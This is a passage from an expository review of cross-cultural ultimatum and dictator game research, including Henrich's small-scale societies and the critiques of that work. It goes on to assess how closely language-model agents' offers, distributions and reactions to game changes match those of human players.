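The team then estimated how offers changed with market integration and religion, holding constant age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, household size and community size. For each extra percentage point of calories that people bought, gifts in the dictator game rose by 0.17 points and offers in the ultimatum game by about 0.10. A community that buys half its calories should give about 8.5 points more in the dictator game than one that buys none. Christians and Muslims offered 10.4 points more in the ultimatum game than people who followed a local religion or none. The difference was 6.4 points in the dictator game, with weaker statistical support, and close to zero in the game with a bystander.

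If the two effects are added, a community that buys all its food and follows a world religion should give about 23 points more as dictators, and offer about 20 points more as proposers, than one that buys no food and has a local religion. These differences are close to the gap between the lowest and highest populations in the study.

The market result held when the team allowed for differences between continents, but the religion result did not. About 89% of participants belonged to a world religion, and those who did not, including all the Hadza participants, were concentrated in a few populations. This makes it hard to separate the effect of religion from whatever else is unusual about those populations, and Henrich et al. call their conclusion about religion tentative.

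Market integration alone accounts for 52% of the variation between populations' mean dictator gifts. New Guinea is the main exception. The Au buy almost none of their food, yet their mean gift was 41% of the stake. The researchers added the Sursurunga to check whether the Au result was due to chance, and the Sursurunga also gave more than their market integration would suggest. Markets may lead people to give strangers a large share, but other factors evidently can too.

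Refusals followed a different pattern, with people in larger communities more willing to refuse low offers. With the other variables at their averages, the statistical model predicted that the smallest offer people would accept would most often be zero in a community of 50 and half the money in a community of 5,000. The researchers argue that gossip can keep people in line in a small community, while a large one needs its members to punish unfairness even when that leaves them worse off. The Gusii, farmers in communities of about 4,000, wanted at least 38% on average. This was ten percentage points more than people in rural Missouri wanted, so Americans are not always the most demanding responders.

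The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts was also far smaller than the 10 to 25 points typical of students. Across the 2010 populations, the average ultimatum offer was 39% and the average dictator gift was 37%. The Samburu and Maragoli gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could refuse, than they offered in the ultimatum game. Some people played more than one of the games, which may have encouraged them to name similar amounts, but the gap seen in students is clearly not universal.

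### How firm are the figures?

Some of the samples are very small. The Machiguenga offers had a standard deviation of 14 points, so with 21 proposers the 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from about 20% to 32%. The interval for the UCLA students, who varied less, is about 44% to 52%. These intervals are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Only ten pairs played among the Kazakhs of Mongolia. If their offers varied as much as the Machiguenga's, their mean of 36% could be off by ten points in either direction.

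The populations that played in both rounds offer another check. In the ultimatum game, the Au's average offer moved only from 43% to 44%. The Hadza's fell from 33% to 26%, and the Tsimane's fell from 37% to 27%, a change too large to be explained by chance alone. In the dictator game, the Orma's average offer rose from 31% to 42%. Henrich et al. consider the ultimatum results replicated, and the Hadza and Tsimane did make low offers both times while the Au did not, but the exact averages are less reliable. A language model told to play as a Tsimane could match one of the two Tsimane averages and miss the other by ten points.

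Camp size probably explains why Hadza offers differed between the two rounds. In the first round, people in the largest camp offered 40% and people in the smaller camps offered 27%. The second-round players came from camps averaging 43 people and offered 26%, almost the same as the smaller camps in the first round. Hadza families frequently move between camps, so the camps are not separate peoples with separate traditions.

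Critics of the 2005 project could also point out that its procedures varied. Some researchers described the money as belonging to the pair, others as belonging to the proposer. Some gathered everyone in one place, while others went from house to house. In Lamalera, the players divided packs of cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling. The researcher working with the Aché explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché share the fat of a hunted animal, which may well have encouraged generous offers.

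Henrich and colleagues reply that large differences also appear when the same researcher uses the same procedure. Henrich's own sessions produced mean offers of 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche and 48% at UCLA. The Achuar and Quichua sessions provide an even better comparison because those players lived in the same place. The team also notes that changes in wording and procedure usually shift students' offers by much less than the differences between these societies. The second project used one protocol throughout and still found mean ultimatum offers from 25% to 51%. Uneven procedures may have distorted individual figures, such as the Aché mean, but they can't account for the overall spread.

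### What do players think the game is about?

Even if all the figures are accurate, they may not mean that some peoples care more about fairness than others. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, point out that the games are odd. A visitor hands someone money for no reason and asks them to share it with a person they know nothing about. The instructions don't say whose money it is, who earned it, or what the two players owe each other, which people would normally want to know before dividing anything.

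Players have to fill in these details, presumably from experience. Whale hunters in Lamalera may regard the money as a joint catch that belongs to both players. Machiguenga and Tsimane gardeners, who mostly work alone, may regard it as their own. If so, the hunters and gardeners could have the same sense of fairness and still divide the money very differently, since nearly everyone thinks that partners should share a joint catch and that people may keep what is theirs. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* makes the same argument with a computer model, in which one rule for fair division gives different results when given different information about who contributed what.

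Some of the field evidence fits this account. In Lamalera, a designated person cuts up each whale and hands fixed shares to the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The stake in the game was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale. Successful Aché hunters often leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, and they take no share of it. The Hadza also share meat, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters.

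These comparisons are persuasive, but the researchers made them after seeing how people played. If the Hadza had made high offers, their meat sharing would have explained that just as well. There is also some evidence against a close link between the games and daily life. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier studies in small-scale societies found little correspondence between anonymous games and how people actually cooperated. The paper's own study did find a correspondence, using a game in which players knew who would receive what.

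Baumard and Sperber suggest a direct test, telling Lamalera and Machiguenga players where the money came from and how the two players are related, then seeing whether the two groups make similar decisions. Researchers have begun to supply that kind of context. *A norm about harvest division* reports an ultimatum game in which villagers divided the harvest from a field that two households had farmed together. But the game involved only one village, so it can't show whether different peoples would agree once they had the same information.

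Unfamiliarity with money is unlikely to explain how the Tsimane, who have little experience of markets, play the dictator game. Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, had 109 Tsimane and 85 Poles each play the game with either money, food or everyday objects. Both groups shared money much as they shared the other goods.

The philosopher Francesco Guala compared the ultimatum game to a thermometer that researchers can carry from place to place to measure how sensitive people are to social norms. In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) objects that the Machiguenga would then count as insensitive to norms, which she considers absurd. They far more likely followed norms of their own and, in effect, played a different game from the students in Los Angeles. A shared script standardises the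 rules but not what the rules mean to the players, so in her view the results have only local significance.

That last step seems too strong. If the game meant something unrelated in each place, a single measurement, the share of food that people buy, would be unlikely to account for half of the variation in mean gifts across 15 populations. Markets might still affect giving by changing how people interpret the game. People who often trade with strangers may learn to see an anonymous partner as entitled to a fair share.

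The objection matters if the 26% is used to predict how Machiguenga villagers would divide wages or the catch from a joint fishing trip, because the source of the money or fish might change how they divide it. Predicting how they will divide a researcher's money doesn't require knowing the reason for the 26%. Baumard and Sperber accept that differences in interpretation are cultural and deserve study.

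### Villages of one people

The 2005 and 2010 projects mostly compare societies, using each society's mean to represent all of its villages. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, anthropologists then at University College London, doubted that a society is the right unit of comparison. They ran the ultimatum game in villages of the Pahari Korwa, a fairly isolated people in central India who, according to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, still depend on hunting and gathering. If shared culture determines what people think is fair, villages with the same culture should play alike.

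The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that the most common offer overall was half, but some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%. That range is wider than the one between the Quichua and Lamalera. Responders accepted all but five offers. Lamba and Mace concluded that differences usually credited to inherited norms of fairness may have other causes.

The two had made a similar argument in 2011 with other games, in which differences between villages accounted for about 4% of the variation. They considered this comparable to the 12% that the 2005 project had found between whole societies. Henrich, Boyd, McElreath and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, replied that a study of one people cannot show how much peoples differ from each other. In the second-round data, they found that differences between societies accounted for 23.5%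 of the variation in ultimatum offers, and differences between communities within a society for 3%. For dictator gifts, the figures were 10.5% and 4.5%. The gap was widest for bystanders' willingness to punish in the third game, at 37.9% and 2.8%.

This answers the 2011 argument well, but it came before the ultimatum study in India, and the range from 30% to 70% is hard to reconcile with a village effect of only 3%. Part of that range may be chance, since an average over a few players can easily be ten points too high or too low. But the first project had also found differences within a people. Among the Tsimane, a person's village was the best predictor of their offer, and the village's distance from the nearest market town did not matter.

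The 2012 reply adds that people who share a culture can hold the same norms and still behave differently in response to local conditions, as the Hadza may do in larger camps. On balance, a person's society usually predicts their play better than their village does. Still, it is risky to treat the mean from one or two villages as the mean for a whole people, and some figures in the 2005 project come from just one community.

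### Comparisons between countries

Differences between countries look much smaller, at least among students. Henrich compiled mean ultimatum offers of 45% in Tokyo and Pittsburgh, 44% in Yogyakarta and 36% in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem mean is closer to that of the Tsimane than to Pittsburgh's. But low offers were riskier in Jerusalem, where students refused a third of all offers, including five of the seven below 20%. The Tsimane refused none.

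Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum experiments and similarly found that responders behaved differently in different regions of the world, but proposers did not offer significantly different amounts. With one exception, the differences had no clear relation to standard scores for national culture. Refusals therefore deserve at least as much attention as offers in studies of cultural influence on this game.

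Countries may differ in how their people play even though their students make similar offers. University students tend to be young, educated and used to markets, so those from different countries may be more alike than other adults from those countries are. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that modern societies could vary in ways that student samples miss. However, the few experiments they knew of with other adults had not found ultimatum play much different from that of students.

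Countries may also differ in how people react to the size of the stake. In *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*, Raihani, Mace and Lamba (2013) recruited players from India and the United States for an online dictator game. Indian players were less generous when they had $10 to divide, while the amount made very little difference to Americans. A dollar buys more in India, so the Indian players could have been reacting to higher real stakes rather than showing a cultural difference.

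*How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* supports the same conclusion with much larger sums. It describes an ultimatum experiment in India with up to 20,000 rupees at stake, slightly more than an average year's income in the area. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused less often. Nearly all offers were below 30%, even for small sums. However, the experimenters had told proposers that the lowest possible offer was the rational one, which probably lowered offers at every stake.

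The largest recent comparison covers cooperation rather than the division of money. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree everywhere. The researchers suggest that culture may matter more for how willing people are to cooperate with strangers in general than for this favouritism.

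## How closely default agents match human play

Researchers often describe language models' play in the ultimatum and dictator games as human-like. Some base this on the average offer alone. Others also compare the range of offers, or check whether models react as people do when the game changes. A model can match people on one of these measures but not on another.

### Four senses of "match"

The mean offer is the easiest part of human play for a model to match. If a model and a group of students both offer 42% on average, that is weak evidence that they play similarly, as it would be for two groups of people. The Au of Papua New Guinea, for example, have the same mean offer as many student groups, but they turn down large offers that students would accept.

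A stricter standard is that the model's choices have the same spread as people's, with gifts of nothing, a fifth, half and so on each making up about the same share of both.

For an even stricter test, researchers can change the game by raising the stake, replacing the partner or having the proposer play as a responder. They can then check whether the model's choices move in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount.

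The strictest standard is that agents act for the same reasons as people. A person may offer half because it seems fair, because the other player might reject a lower offer, or because someone is watching. Players with different reasons can make identical offers in one game and very different ones in another, so reasons matter most for predicting play in a new setting.

A model can have the right mean but the wrong spread. Suppose ten people play the dictator game with $10. Four give nothing, two give $2, one gives $4, two give $5 and one gives all $10. Their average gift is $2.80, or 28%, which is also the average in Engel's meta-analysis. A model that gives $2.80 every time has the right mean, but nobody in the group gave that amount. An estimate based on the model would also be that nobody keeps everything, when four of the ten people do.

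Researchers often measure such differences with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of choices has to change to become the other. Turning the model's ten gifts into the human ones means lowering four by $2.80 and two by $0.80, and raising the other four by $1.20, $2.20, $2.20 and $7.20. These changes add up to $25.60, or $2.56 per gift, which is about 26 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

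### How the comparison began

In 2023, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used language models to simulate many different participants in classic experiments, including responders in the ultimatum game. The same year, the economist John Horton gave models an endowment and a set of preferences and reproduced several known results about how people share money. He called simulated participants "homo silicus", after *homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory.

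In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published what they called a Turing test of behaviour. They compared ChatGPT's choices in economic games with those of people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. In Alan Turing's original test, by contrast, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both.

Later papers have cited this work to support nearly opposite conclusions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) lists it as evidence that GPT-4 reproduces the human range of choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, cite it as evidence that models have struggled to replicate the ultimatum game. Both readings may be partly right, since a model's choices can stay within the human range without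 matching how often people make each one.

The early papers also contained warnings. Aher and colleagues described a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants gave unnaturally accurate answers. By 2026, the usual summary was that models are fairer than people, though recent results vary too much for that to describe them all. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes models as fairer in both games and concludes that they are reliable stand-ins only where people play roughly as classical theory predicts. That would rule out using them as stand-ins in these two games, where people depart from the theory a great deal.

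### Average offers and gifts

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Each model sometimes played for itself and sometimes advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times and gave the models no personality. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder. The table shows the averages over all conditions.

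| Model | Mean offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the self-interested player of economic theory. The larger Llama model's mean offer is within the usual human range of 40% to 45%. Mistral and the smaller Llama offer well over half, which very few human proposers do. The highest and lowest models differ by about 60 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the Quichua and the whale hunters of Lamalera.

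Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested whether models' average offers matched those of humans. In the ultimatum game, a model passed if the 90% confidence interval for its average offer lay within five percentage points of 40%, the average from a meta-analysis of human experiments. Of 12 models with publicly available weights, only Qwen2.5-14B passed. None passed the same test in the dictator game, where the human average was 28%.

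Whether the models look human-like depends heavily on the benchmark. Seven of the 12 offered between 47% and 51% on average, which did not match the mean human offer but was close to the most common one, an equal split.

Equal splits are also common in the dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models, mostly small or older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, and found that most of them typically gave half. That is nearly twice what the average person gives. When the models didn't give half, they usually gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more likely than the others to keep it.

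Asking a model to predict what people will do doesn't necessarily remove this generosity. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) cites work by Valerio Capraro and colleagues in which GPT-4o consistently underestimated how selfishly people play the dictator game, which they called an "optimistic bias".

### The missing variety

Models that match the average human offer tend not to match how much human offers vary. Qwen2.5-14B, the only model to pass Bin Tareaf's test, averaged 40% in each of six runs of 50 games, with almost no difference between runs. It must have made nearly the same offer every time. People also average about 40%, but many offer half and others offer 20% or 30%.

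Llama 3.3 70B's mean of 44% is in the human range, but it is misleading for a different reason. It averages offers of about 92% when the model played for itself and recommendations of about 20% when it advised a person, both outside that range.

In Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games, about 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything, which leaves roughly 42% who give some other amount. Ma compared this distribution with the choices of GPT-4o and open models from four families. Most of the models usually gave nothing or half, and rarely an amount in between. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had the most continuous spread of choices, but it also differed from the human distribution.

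Ma gave each agent a random age, income, occupation and other traits, with options taken from two large American surveys, and one of 16 personality types, so these were not default agents. Their choices could be expected to vary more than those of default agents, but they still clustered.

The problem persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including some released as late as July 2026, with records of human play from MobLab. The prompt described the model only as a player in an economics game. Responders named the smallest offer they would accept. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between each model's choices and the human players' choices, on a scale from 0 to 100.

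| Model | Dictator | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Centaur-70B | 26.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Random resamples of the human data differed from the original data by about two points, averaged over the nine games in the test. All of the models differed from it by much more.

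All nine commercial models, from three companies, had a dictator distance of exactly 25.8. Most likely, they all gave the same amount every time, probably half. If so, a researcher who checked a Claude result against GPT or Gemini would learn nothing from their agreement.

DeepSeek V3.2 played more like people in all three roles than the three leading commercial models in the table, though it was not a stronger model in general. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, came closest of the five models as a proposer and responder but did no better than the commercial models as a dictator. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes a line of research in which models become more predictable as they become more capable. If that continues, more capable models may be worse stand-ins for a varied group of people.

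The same models can often describe the human spread much better than they can reproduce it. Besides asking each model for one choice many times, Huang and colleagues asked it once for the full range of human choices, with a probability for each. With the second method, the average distance across the nine games fell from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5, from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers who want to forecast human play may therefore get better results by asking the model for a forecast than by having it play a hundred games. However, an accurate description may only repeat published results, so it is not evidence that the model itself plays like a person.

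### When the game changes

Students offer 10 to 25 percentage points more as proposers than they give as dictators. A model that offers half in both games will look roughly human as a proposer and far too generous as a dictator. Huang and colleagues found this pattern among the commercial models they tested. These models may score well as proposers because they tend to split equally in general, without allowing for the risk of refusal.

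These models matched people less closely as responders than as proposers. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer was close to the human average, but it would accept 10%, an offer that many students refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol was within nine points of people as a proposer and 29 points away as a responder. Kitadai and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a persona, all three offered 40% to 50% and accepted nearly every offer above 20%.

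Models respond inconsistently to higher stakes. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the smaller Llama's offer by about 13 points, the larger Llama's by 9, and Mistral's and DeepSeek's by 5, but raised Gemma's by 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. People's offers change little over moderate stakes and appear to fall when the sums are very large, so the models that lowered their offers at least changed in the same direction as people. In the dictator game, Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away a larger share of larger sums, while people give a smaller one.

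Who receives the offer can matter more than how much money is at stake. According to Araujo and Uhlig's statistical model, DeepSeek advised a person with $10 to offer about 49% to another person but only 10% to an AI. Gemma was, on average, less generous to people than to AIs. The human benchmarks come from people playing with other people, so we can't use them to tell which reaction is more human-like. Nor can we use them to tell whether it is fairer to compare people with a model that plays for itself or one that advises a person, a choice that changes the larger Llama's offer by about 70 percentage points.

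Ma compared more of these reactions, and the effects of personal traits, with earlier findings in people. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human findings on 10 of 14 factors and GPT-4o on only two. In the most consistent result, eight of ten models gave more to a stranger whom the dictator would meet after the game. Like people, most models also transferred less when the rules allowed them to take money from the other player. The effect of the stake was mixed, even within model families. Larger models were not reliably closer to people than smaller ones.

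A Heidelberg University study shows that people and models can behave in opposite ways even when their averages match almost perfectly. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 400,000 decisions by 17 open models with those of 4,166 people. Proposers had €40 and could offer half or 20% of it, and responders had to accept or refuse an offer of 20%. The researchers described most of the agents as having one of five levels of the "dark factor" of personality, a measure of how far someone puts personal gain above harm to others. A questionnaire had measured the same trait in the human participants.

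Across all prompts, the models accepted the 20% offer 80.4% of the time and people accepted it 81.0% of the time, a difference well within chance. But among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the least to the most selfish group. Among the models, it rose from 69% at the lowest level of selfishness to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75%. Five models accepted every offer at every level. Parts of the paper describe the opposite trend in people, but its figures show that more selfish people refused more often.

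The models did better as proposers in one respect, because more selfish descriptions led to fewer equal offers, as in people. But the models reacted more strongly than people did, with equal offers falling from 91% to 17%, compared with 90% to 34% for people. The average share of equal offers also differed, at 53% for the models and 81% for people. Individual models ranged from 2% to 86%.

Models also react to changes that should make no difference. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". In two of the 12 models Bin Tareaf tested, changes in layout or labelling that added no information moved the average ultimatum offer by nearly 50 points. Each version of the prompt was tested in only 100 games, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is larger than almost any difference between human societies.

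### Do models act for human reasons?

It is hard to establish why a model made an offer, but one approach is to change the payoffs so that a player who follows them behaves differently from one who repeats a familiar pattern. Bin Tareaf did this with responders, giving models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then in a version where refusing paid the responder 40 points. In the second version, a responder who wants money should refuse anything below 40, and so should one who dislikes unfair treatment. A responder would accept 33 or 37 only if it were repeating the pattern typical of published human results, which is to refuse offers below about a third.

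Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, set its limit correctly. It was also the only one trained to reason before answering. It refused offers of up to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which lost it points. The only apparent explanation is that its limit resembled the human one in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

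Bin Tareaf did not run the altered game with people, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how closely the models match them. But hardly anyone who understood the rules would take 10 points instead of 40. At least some models that accept and refuse offers like people in the standard game evidently don't weigh the payoffs as people would.

Researchers can also ask models to explain their choices. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, models often justified generous offers as a way to avoid refusal, much as people do. But some of their advice was absurd. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that it would accept. Other models recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy of copying the other player's last move, even though the game had only one round.

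GPT-5 mini usually assumed that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, but people don't always do so. Araujo and Uhlig estimated that if human responders refuse offers below 25%, a person who followed GPT-5 mini's advice would lose about 92% of what the best offer could earn.

Explanations like these are weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible justification that had nothing to do with its choice. Araujo and Uhlig warn about this, but they also use the explanations to argue that models rarely copy answers from the research literature. Bin Tareaf's altered game is a better test of copying, and the Qwen3-32B result suggests that models sometimes do copy.

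Ma looked for subtler signs by counting types of words in the models' explanations. In people, certain types of words are associated with compassion and empathy, so they should appear more often alongside larger gifts. In most models, words for positive emotion and for belonging, such as "friends" and "our", were more common alongside larger gifts. The other types showed no consistent pattern.

### Agents with the traits of real people

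Some researchers have tried to improve the match by replacing default agents with agents based on real people. Kitadai and colleagues used a survey of 1,000 people in the United States that measured 21 traits relevant to economic decisions, including altruism, trust, patience, attitudes to risk and willingness to punish others. They created 1,000 agents, each with the measured traits, age and gender of one respondent. They set the temperature to zero, so differences between the agents' choices had to come from these descriptions.

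The best set of traits reduced the distance between agent and human responders by 58% to 69%, depending on the model. The agents became more likely to refuse low offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Proposers improved by only 14% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had offered 40% almost every time, now mostly offered 50%, so its offers were still concentrated on one value.

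The researchers suggest that proposing is harder to steer because it requires a guess about the other player. But the responders may have improved simply because the descriptions included how much each person disliked having less than others and how willing they were to punish, which is close to telling the agent how to respond to a low offer.

The human offers and refusals came from classroom experiments that Po-Hsuan Lin and colleagues published in 2020, not from the people whose traits the agents were given. The study can therefore show that a thousand simulated Americans resemble classroom players as a group, but not that any agent plays like the person it is based on.

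Huang and colleagues could check predictions for individuals because many MobLab users had played several games. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a person's choices in other games and asked for that person's choice as a dictator, the distance between its predictions and the overall distribution of human gifts fell from 25.8 to 5.2. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 8.1. Both models thus produced a realistic mix of gifts, but their predictions for individual people were still off by more than 20 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

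Both methods need detailed records from the population the agents are supposed to represent. Kitadai and colleagues had such records for Americans, but nobody has collected them for most of the world's peoples.

### Which humans?

These studies all took their human benchmarks from existing data or earlier research instead of running their own games with people, and in some cases the benchmark is a single number. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) set the norms themselves, based on the literature. They told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game of up to five rounds, then scored them against the range expected for each type. For example, a fair player should propose or accept 50%, and a greedy proposer should keep at least 70%.

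| Study | Who the "humans" were | Form of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Araujo and Uhlig | Participants in earlier experiments | Offers of 40% to 50%, from reviews |
| Bin Tareaf | Participants in earlier experiments | Averages from meta-analyses |
| Einwiller and colleagues | Participants in earlier experiments | Average gift of 28%, from Engel |
| Ma | Participants in earlier experiments | Spread of gifts from Engel, and expected effects from a review |
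| Yadav and colleagues | No specific group | Ranges set by the researchers |
| Ferraz and colleagues | 4,166 people in a study by two German psychologists | Individual choices |
| Huang and colleagues | MobLab users from more than 50 countries | Individual choices |
| Kitadai and colleagues | Classroom players; traits from 1,000 people in the United States | Individual choices |

Four of the eight benchmarks come from literature reviews or meta-analyses, so they reflect the samples earlier researchers used. Ma acknowledges that the benchmark is largely a product of research on WEIRD populations. The agents' personas were also American, and much of the models' training text comes from North America and Europe, so Ma warns that such comparisons could turn one culture's behaviour into a universal standard.

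The MobLab data are the most international, but people who play economics games for a class are unusually well educated wherever they live. Huang and colleagues also pool all the countries, so their results can't show whether a model is closer to players in one country than in another.

Yadav and colleagues cite the 2005 study of 15 small-scale societies as one source for their norms, but they use a single norm of 50% for fair players, which leaves out the variation across societies that made the study important.

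Even the more conventional human benchmarks differ. When offered 20%, people in the Heidelberg comparison accepted 81% of the time, whereas students typically accept about half the time. The difference may come from the people themselves or from the rules, since proposers in the Heidelberg game had only two options. A model that accepts such offers 80% of the time matches the Heidelberg group and clearly differs from the students, although papers could describe either group as "humans".

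### Is there a stable match?

Default agents do not match people closely or consistently enough to show that language models generally play like humans. The match is best for proposers in the ultimatum game, where many models offer 40% to 50%. But half is an obvious choice, and a player could arrive at it by habit, from a sense of fairness or by carefully estimating the chance of refusal. The same habit makes models far more generous than people in the dictator game.

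The sceptical case has limits too. Several of the worst results come from small models, and researchers have tested far fewer variations of the game on the newest ones. DeepSeek V3.2, given no persona, came within about eight points of MobLab players' spread of choices as both proposer and responder. That is a real match, but it covers one model, one wording and one group of players, and the same model was nearly 14 points away as a dictator.

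Researchers can still find a model that plays enough like people for a particular purpose if they test the exact model, prompt and role and compare the results with play by people from a known population. They would have to repeat the test when the model changes, because neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicts how human-like its play will be.

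## Whose behaviour the training text carries

A default agent that offers half the money could have learned to do so in three ways. It may reproduce how people share and bargain in its training text. It may repeat the results of published ultimatum and dictator experiments, which that text also includes. Or the later training that made it an assistant may have favoured fair-sounding answers. The difference matters because a model that repeats published results adds nothing to them, and a model trained to sound fair may not resemble any population.

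### Three routes to the same offer

The text that a language model first learns to predict contains many accounts of people dividing things, such as flatmates splitting a bill, heirs arguing over a house, or traders haggling. To predict such passages well, the model has to learn how they usually continue, for example that friends who share a taxi tend to pay equal amounts. When a prompt later describes two players and $100, continuations that fit similar passages become more likely. If models play this way, their offers should change with the everyday situation the prompt resembles, and should lean towards the customs of the people who wrote the most training text.

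Training text is not a sample of how people behave. People probably write more about how one ought to share than about money they quietly kept. A model could therefore divide money more evenly than the people who wrote the text it learned from.

A model may also simply repeat the usual finding, because papers, textbooks and lecture notes describe the two games in nearly the same words that researchers use in their prompts. If it does, it should reproduce the published figures even when the payoffs change. Most published experiments used Western students, so a model that recalled them would match WEIRD players without having learned anything about how they share in daily life.

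In post-training, by contrast, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This can affect how a model plays a dictator game even if the raters never see one. If raters generally prefer considerate answers, "I would give half" becomes more likely relative to "I would keep it all". The table shows roughly what one would expect if a single route were responsible for a model's play.

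| | Everyday text | Recall of experiments | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | Depends on the story | 28% on average, often zero | Half or more |
| Reply to a 20% offer | Depends on the story | Refuses about half the time | Usually accepts |
| After a change in payoffs | Adapts | Keeps to the published pattern | Stays agreeable |
| Model before post-training | Plays the same way | Plays the same way | Plays differently |

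An ultimatum offer of about half could come from recall of published results, from post-training, or from a norm of equal shares in everyday text, so ultimatum offers barely help to tell these explanations apart. Dictator gifts are more informative. Many default agents give half, well above the published average, which counts against simple recall but fits either of the other two explanations.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

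A base model is one that has not yet gone through post-training. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to choose, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". They then checked these probabilities against 10,050 real decisions.

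In games with several rounds, the base model predicted people's behaviour better than its post-trained version in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In bargaining, where two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum, it did better in 75 comparisons and worse in four. Base models still won about five to one when both versions received identical text, so the prompt format did not cause the difference. The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of and away from the bluffing and retaliation they actually engage in.

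The result reversed in single-round games, where post-trained models won about four to one. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. It's unclear whether this advantage would extend to the ultimatum and dictator games, which also have only one round. The single-round games in this test gave each player two options, and people's choices followed the theoretical equilibrium fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62, whereas human proposers and dictators depart a great deal from the standard prediction. The study also measured how well models predict people, not how they play. Running the dictator game on both versions of the same model would be a more direct test.

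*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 leading models from seven developers on 38 games. The models became alike in competitive games but not in cooperative ones. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so differences in cooperation between their models may well come from what each company does after training on that text, although their private data differ too.

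### Disguising the game

A researcher who suspects recall can reword the game, perhaps as two neighbours dividing a harvest. If the offers change a lot, the model was probably responding to the standard wording, but recall remains possible even if they don't change. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) shows why, using a well-known multiple-choice exam. Five of six models could reproduce some questions word for word, and their accuracy fell when the researchers rephrased the questions. DeepSeek-R1 reproduced none word for word but could reconstruct much of the material, and rephrasing hardly affected its accuracy. The paper concludes that only genuinely new material can detect this kind of memory.

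Changing a game's payoffs makes it new material, because the published answer is no longer correct. Bin Tareaf paid responders for refusing offers, and made similar changes to other games, such as a repeated dilemma in which cooperation always paid best. In the altered ultimatum game, Qwen3-32B kept to a human-like limit on the offers it accepted, probably because it was relying on recall. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, which looks more like trained agreeableness or a failure to follow the rules.

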